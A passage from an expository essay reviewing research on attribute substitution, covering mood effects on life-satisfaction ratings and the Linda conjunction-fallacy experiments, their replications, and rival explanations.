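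Substitution offers a partial defence here. If everyone answered the question about life by reporting their current mood, satisfaction would change as much as mood did, but it should not change more. The defence also requires nearly everyone to report their mood and consider nothing else, which is a much stronger claim than that people take their mood into account.

Yap and colleagues (2017) then ran nine studies of mood and life satisfaction, with samples of between 118 and 401 people. According to Lucas, a co-author, these samples were five to ten times as large as the originals. Most effects were not significant, and the significant ones were considerably smaller than in the earlier experiments. Pooling the nine studies gave a d of about 0.15, less than a tenth of the earlier average. That would be about a quarter of a point on the scale used in the telephone interviews.

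An effect of 0.15 standard deviations makes it unlikely that most people substituted their mood for their satisfaction with life. Suppose again that a procedure raises mood by one standard deviation, and that ratings of mood and of life vary equally widely. A rise of 0.15 in satisfaction could then mean that about 15% of people reported their mood instead of their satisfaction with life or, as with dating, that everyone gave their mood a little weight.

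Lucas's summary of the nine studies covers the effect of mood but gives no results for misattribution. Baker (2016), in *Lay theories and the correction of mood influences on judgments*, tested misattribution with 293 participants. Some first completed a "room survey" that let them attribute their feelings to the room, as in the first of the 1983 experiments. The participants then did a writing task designed to put them in a negative or neutral mood, and rated their lives. Neither the mood task nor the chance to blame the room affected their ratings.

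This result is limited evidence against the misattribution account, because the mood task in Baker's study had not lowered satisfaction, so there was no effect for blaming the room to remove. Baker was also one of Yap's co-authors, so the thesis may not be independent of the nine studies. A better test would need a procedure that reliably lowers satisfaction. With an effect of 0.15, it would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of just detecting the drop in satisfaction, before testing whether blaming the room removes it.

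### How much life satisfaction varies from day to day

Researchers can also study whether life satisfaction changes with natural changes in mood. In a study that Lucas describes, Michael Eid and Ed Diener measured people's mood and life satisfaction several times over three months. Mood fluctuated considerably but life satisfaction did not, and the temporary changes in life satisfaction were only weakly related to changes in mood. This method avoids the artificiality of the laboratory and does not depend on the weather having a strong effect.

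Answers to a single question about life satisfaction are still quite inconsistent. In the interviews analysed by Lucas, Freedman and Cornman, ratings about an hour apart correlated at only .62. Daily mood is unlikely to explain much of this, because it has little time to change in an hour. Some people may hesitate between a 7 and an 8 and choose differently the second time. Both ratings also correlated with the person's answers in previous years at about .40 to .50, the later one no less strongly than the first.

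Lucas reports two estimates that give a rough idea of how much of the variation in life satisfaction daily mood could explain. He and Brent Donnellan first used long-running surveys to separate the stable and slowly changing parts of life satisfaction, about 67% of the variation, from everything specific to one occasion. In a later analysis, they also separated genuine short-term changes from random error, and the reliable share, which includes those changes, was about 75%. The difference suggests that short-term changes of every kind account for roughly 8% of the variation, though the two analyses used different sets of surveys. Even if mood caused all of these changes, a person's departure from their usual mood would correlate with their life satisfaction at no more than about .28.

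## The Linda problem: resemblance in place of probability

In the Linda problem, people judge probabilities, and most give an answer that cannot be right. The answers in the dating and weather studies can't be checked this way, because nobody can say how satisfied the students should have been with their lives.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a philosophy degree, and as a student she cared about social justice and discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people choose the feminist bank teller.

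If five of 100 women who fit this description are bank tellers, and four of those five are feminists, then a woman picked at random from the 100 has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. If all five were feminists, the two chances would be equal. The second can never be larger, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). People who judge "A and B" more probable than A commit the conjunction fallacy.

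### The 1983 experiments

Tversky and Kahneman first hid the comparison between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" in a list of eight statements about Linda, which also included that she teaches in an elementary school and that she sells insurance. When people ranked the statements by probability, nearly everyone put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". The researchers then tried versions that made the comparison increasingly obvious. In all the versions below, people saw both statements.

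| Task | Participants | Share who erred |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 undergraduates without statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements | 53 graduate and medical students with some statistics | 90% |
| Rank eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of the two | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
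| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose one to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics made no difference when people ranked the long list, but it helped considerably when the two statements stood side by side.

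In another version, separate groups ranked statements by probability, with 1 the most probable. One group's list included the feminist bank teller, and the other's included the two simple statements, "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement". Among 86 undergraduates, the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 relative to the five other statements, and the bank teller had an average rank of 4.4. Tversky and Kahneman had expected this result, but they were surprised that people who saw both the bank teller and the feminist bank teller in one list did no better.

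The error depends on the description. When the researchers called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

### Ranking by resemblance

Another 88 undergraduates ranked the eight statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group. Among the three key statements, 85% ranked the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. This order is reasonable, since a feminist bank teller fits her better than a bank teller does. The average resemblance and probability ranks correlated at .98, or .99 according to Kahneman's Nobel lecture. The correlation for Tom W. was about the same, at .97.

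Kahneman and Frederick treat the agreement between the resemblance and probability rankings as the main evidence for substitution. The conjunction error shows only that something other than the conjunction rule guided people's answers, and many processes could produce it. Substitution also predicts how people will rank the whole list. Kahneman adds that the average ranks were widely spread, which could happen only if participants largely agreed with one another.

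However, the correlation for Linda is weaker evidence than it looks. Two rankings of eight items that differ only in the order of two neighbours still correlate at .98, so people could have obeyed the conjunction rule and produced nearly the same figure. People who used the description sensibly to judge probability would also rank "feminist" near the top and "bank teller" near the bottom, as they would if judging by resemblance. Stronger evidence is that 85% of one group ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller by resemblance, and 89% of another group did so by probability. The Tom W. rankings complement this because the researchers designed that problem so that resemblance conflicted with the size of each field.

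As with Tom W., people may have taken "probable" to mean "fitting", or judged some other property correlated with resemblance. The agreement between the two judgments also does not show that one completely replaced the other. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman proposed more cautiously that an easy judgment biases a harder one, sometimes by acting as an anchor.

One of their other problems fits the cautious version better. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% committed the fallacy by giving a higher figure for the second question, and their answers to it averaged 45%. The easier question of how common heart attacks are among men over 55 may have raised their estimates, but they had not simply answered that question instead. When the researchers put it to 55 other students,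 the average answer was 59%.

### Do people hear a different question?

Participants might take "a bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist when they see it next to "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement". On that reading, choosing the feminist bank teller doesn't violate the rules of probability. Tversky and Kahneman introduced the rating scale to test this, because people can sensibly rate two statements even if one includes the other. The error rate barely fell with the scale, but it fell to 57% when they added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to "a bank teller", so the implied contrast may explain some of the answers.

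It does not explain why the effect also appears when separate groups each judge only one of the statements and so have no contrast to interpret. It also does not fit the results from 103 physicians who ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91% ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone. Afterwards, 62 of the physicians answered a question about how they had interpreted the single symptom, and 60 said they had assumed the patient might have other symptoms too.

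The word "probable" is a more serious difficulty, because in everyday use it can mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people choose such a meaning because the description of Linda would otherwise seem irrelevant, violating Grice's maxim of relevance. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 committed the fallacy. The students then explained "probability" to an imaginary person who was not a native speaker of German. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had committed the fallacy gave none of these.

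These paraphrases show that the word is ambiguous, but many do not justify the answer. The most common was "possibility", and Linda can possibly be a feminist bank teller only if she can possibly be a bank teller. The students gave their paraphrases after ranking the statements, so some may have been describing what they had just done. Few mentioned similarity, but this is only weak evidence against substitution, because people who substitute without noticing would not report it.

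In their second study, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked some of the 90 Salzburg students how typical Linda was of each group before asking about probability. The typicality question should make the word "probability" less ambiguous, since a questioner is unlikely to ask for the same answer twice. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud. Kahneman's account can also explain this result, because people who have just judged typicality may notice that probability is different. Of the 16 students who thought aloud after the typicality question and ranked the feminist bank teller last, only five mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers. Another seven thought the two descriptions were incompatible.

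Misreading "probable" may explain some of the errors, because people did better in a betting version that left the word out, but 56% still chose the bet that could not be more likely to win. Tversky and Kahneman also had 260 students bet on a sequence of colours turning up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Over 60% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, with or without real money at stake. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it cannot be more likely, but it has a higher share of greens and looks more like the die. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that students may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds, regardless of order. In that case the longer sequence is the better bet, with a chance of .082 against .041.

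When Tversky and Kahneman talked to participants afterwards, most of the untrained students accepted the conjunction rule and did not defend their answers. But one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." That student may have understood probability but not realised that the question had a correct answer.

### Money and discussion

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, asked 361 students in California to choose between the two statements. Some worked alone, and others discussed the question in pairs or threes before answering individually. Students earned $4 for the correct answer in half of the conditions and $2 for any answer in the rest.

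| Condition | $2 for any answer | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% of 86 erred | 33% of 94 erred |
| In pairs | 48% of 56 erred | 13% of 38 erred |
| In threes | 26% of 39 erred | 10% of 48 erred |

Even without an incentive, students working alone had an error rate far below the 85% reported in 1983. Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is not a serious concern for economics, because people usually consult others before important decisions.

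Discussion reduced errors less than it would have if anyone who saw the answer could convince the rest. In that case, a group would fail only when all its members would have failed alone. With an individual error rate of 58%, that would happen in 34% of pairs and 20% of groups of three. The observed error rates were 48% and 26%.

The results are weaker evidence about the mechanism, because substitution also predicts fewer errors when people try harder or when someone else spots the mistake. The researchers also told the students who were offered $4 that there was a correct answer. Even without extra effort, this could have led them to read "probable" mathematically, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer would expect.

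In other sessions, Charness and colleagues left the word "single" out of the description, and the error rate among students working alone for $2 fell from 58% to 36%. Being single may make Linda seem more like a feminist, but the researchers did not measure resemblance.

### Counting women instead of judging probability

The error becomes much rarer when people estimate counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, instead of what percentage had. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists, and how many were both. None of the 20 students in Munich made the error, and only 3 of the 23 in Salzburg did.

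Tversky and Kahneman explained this by saying that numbers help people picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that "how many" has only mathematical meanings. To test the two explanations, they described Linda as an individual, left out the figure of 200 and asked how many "of these women" were bank tellers. Only 4 of 25 students erred. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one chosen at random was a bank teller, 16 of 24 erred. These results favour Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation, although "how many of these women" may itself be enough to make people picture a group.

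In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky replied that the error would return if separate groups estimated the two numbers, because then nobody could compare them, and it did. Ralph Hertwig objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone who is either, just as "friends and colleagues" at a party includes friends who are not colleagues. In an experiment in Munich, groups of 30 students estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimates were 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Nearly a third of those who read the ambiguous phrase asked what it meant.

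### Opponents design a test together

Hertwig and Kahneman then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents agree on a test before they see the data. They asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, giving each group only one. They asked the same about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, who might be an artist but was unlikely to be a Republican.

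The crucial phrase was "bank tellers and are feminists", which can hardly mean everyone who is either a bank teller or a feminist. Hertwig predicted that this phrase would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. In the first experiment, with about 108 people per group, the effect persisted for Linda, as Kahneman had predicted. Even "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and", received a higher average estimate than "bank tellers". The James problem, however, showed no effect with any phrase.

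Participants in that experiment had also estimated the number of high-school teachers among the women, which might have prompted comparisons. The second experiment omitted this item at Hertwig's suggestion, and the effect vanished with "and are" but not with "and". Kahneman proposed a third experiment with five extra items, which participants ranked before giving estimates. The effect appeared with both phrases, for Linda and for James.

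Hertwig accepted that ambiguity mattered less in the first and third experiments, but argued that the choice of extra items could make the effect appear or disappear. In the third experiment, the estimate for bank tellers was much lower than in the second, while the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" was almost the same. Kahneman, who had not expected the second experiment's result, suggested that people think more analytically about a single item. He predicted that giving them a second mental task would bring the effect back.

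In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in a preregistered study with 1,032 people recruited online. As in the second experiment, they used no extra items. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

| Description | 2001: one extra item | 2001: none | 2001: five | 2021: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
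| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| "bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| "bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| "Republicans and artists" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| "Republicans and are artists" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

For Linda, both "and" and "and are" raised the estimate by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49 and 0.50). The result for "and" alone could have come from a minority who misread it. The average estimate for feminists was 58, so if 18% of people had counted everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist, the average would have risen from about 10 to about 19. In that case, "and are" should have lowered the average again, but the difference between the two phrases was close to zero (d = −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.14).

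The replication also undermines Kahneman's explanation of the second experiment. People again judged a single item, yet the effect appeared with "and are". The simplest conclusion is that the 2001 result was a chance finding or depended on something about those participants.

For James, the estimates went slightly in the wrong direction, with d = −0.17 for "and" and −0.15 for "and are". Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James seems less like an artist than Linda seems like a feminist, since people thought that only 36 out of 100 men like him would be artists. Tversky and Kahneman had also found far fewer errors when the two parts of a statement clash, as "Republican" and "artist" may do. Either explanation could reconcile the result with substitution, but both came after the result. To test them, one group would have to rate how closely James resembles a Republican and how closely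 he resembles a Republican artist. If he resembles the Republican artist more, substitution predicts an effect that did not occur.

### Support instead of resemblance

A rival account holds that people judge how strongly the description supports each statement. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, developed this idea using inductive confirmation, the degree to which evidence makes a hypothesis more credible than it was before. One simple measure is the change in probability:

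P(h | e) − P(h)

Here P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h | e) is its probability afterwards. The evidence confirms the hypothesis if the result is positive and disconfirms it if negative.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 women are bank tellers, and 4 of those 20 are feminists. Among 1,000 women like Linda, suppose that 10 are bank tellers and 8 of those are feminists. The description then lowers the probability that Linda is a bank teller from 2% to 1%, but raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.4% to 0.8%. She is still less likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but the description supports only the statement that she is a feminist bank teller. People who ranked the two statements by how much the description supports them would rank that one higher, and they would have judged the evidence correctly.

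This could still be attribute substitution, with support rather than resemblance as the heuristic attribute. The near-perfect correlation between resemblance and probability rankings is consistent with either attribute, because a description that makes Linda resemble a feminist also supports the statement that she is one.

The confirmation account has the advantage of covering cases with no description of a person from which to judge resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a Mr. F. had been picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the heart attack belonged to Mr. F. and the age to an unrelated Mr. G., only 29% of 90 students made the error. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this difference to the causal link between age and heart attacks. On the confirmation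 account, a man's heart attack is evidence that he is over 55, but not evidence about another man's age.

Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) tested the account in four studies that separated how probable the added statement was from how well the evidence supported it. One problem concerned Ollie, who has a degree in violin performance. He probably owns an umbrella, since most people do. His degree gives no further reason to expect that, but it does give a reason to expect that he teaches music. People made the error more often when "is an expert mountaineer" was paired with "gives music lessons" than with "owns an umbrella".

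This is good evidence against the idea that any probable addition produces the fallacy, but weaker evidence against the resemblance explanation, because giving music lessons also makes Ollie seem more like a typical violinist.

Schupbach (2012), in *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?*, tested the account in three experiments, found less favourable results and criticised it. Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation*, replied with new data and argued that his findings did not undermine their view.

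Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, gave five problems, including Linda and Ollie, to 80 students and staff at a British university. Participants estimated the probabilities and then judged how strongly each piece of evidence supported each statement. Those who saw more support for the added statement also thought it more probable, but they were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy and did not give the combined statement a significantly higher probability.

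This result counts against the account, because if people report support in place of probability, the strength of that support should matter. However, Fisk and colleagues chose only additions that the evidence supported, and none like the umbrella, so support may have varied too little for them to detect its effect on the fallacy.
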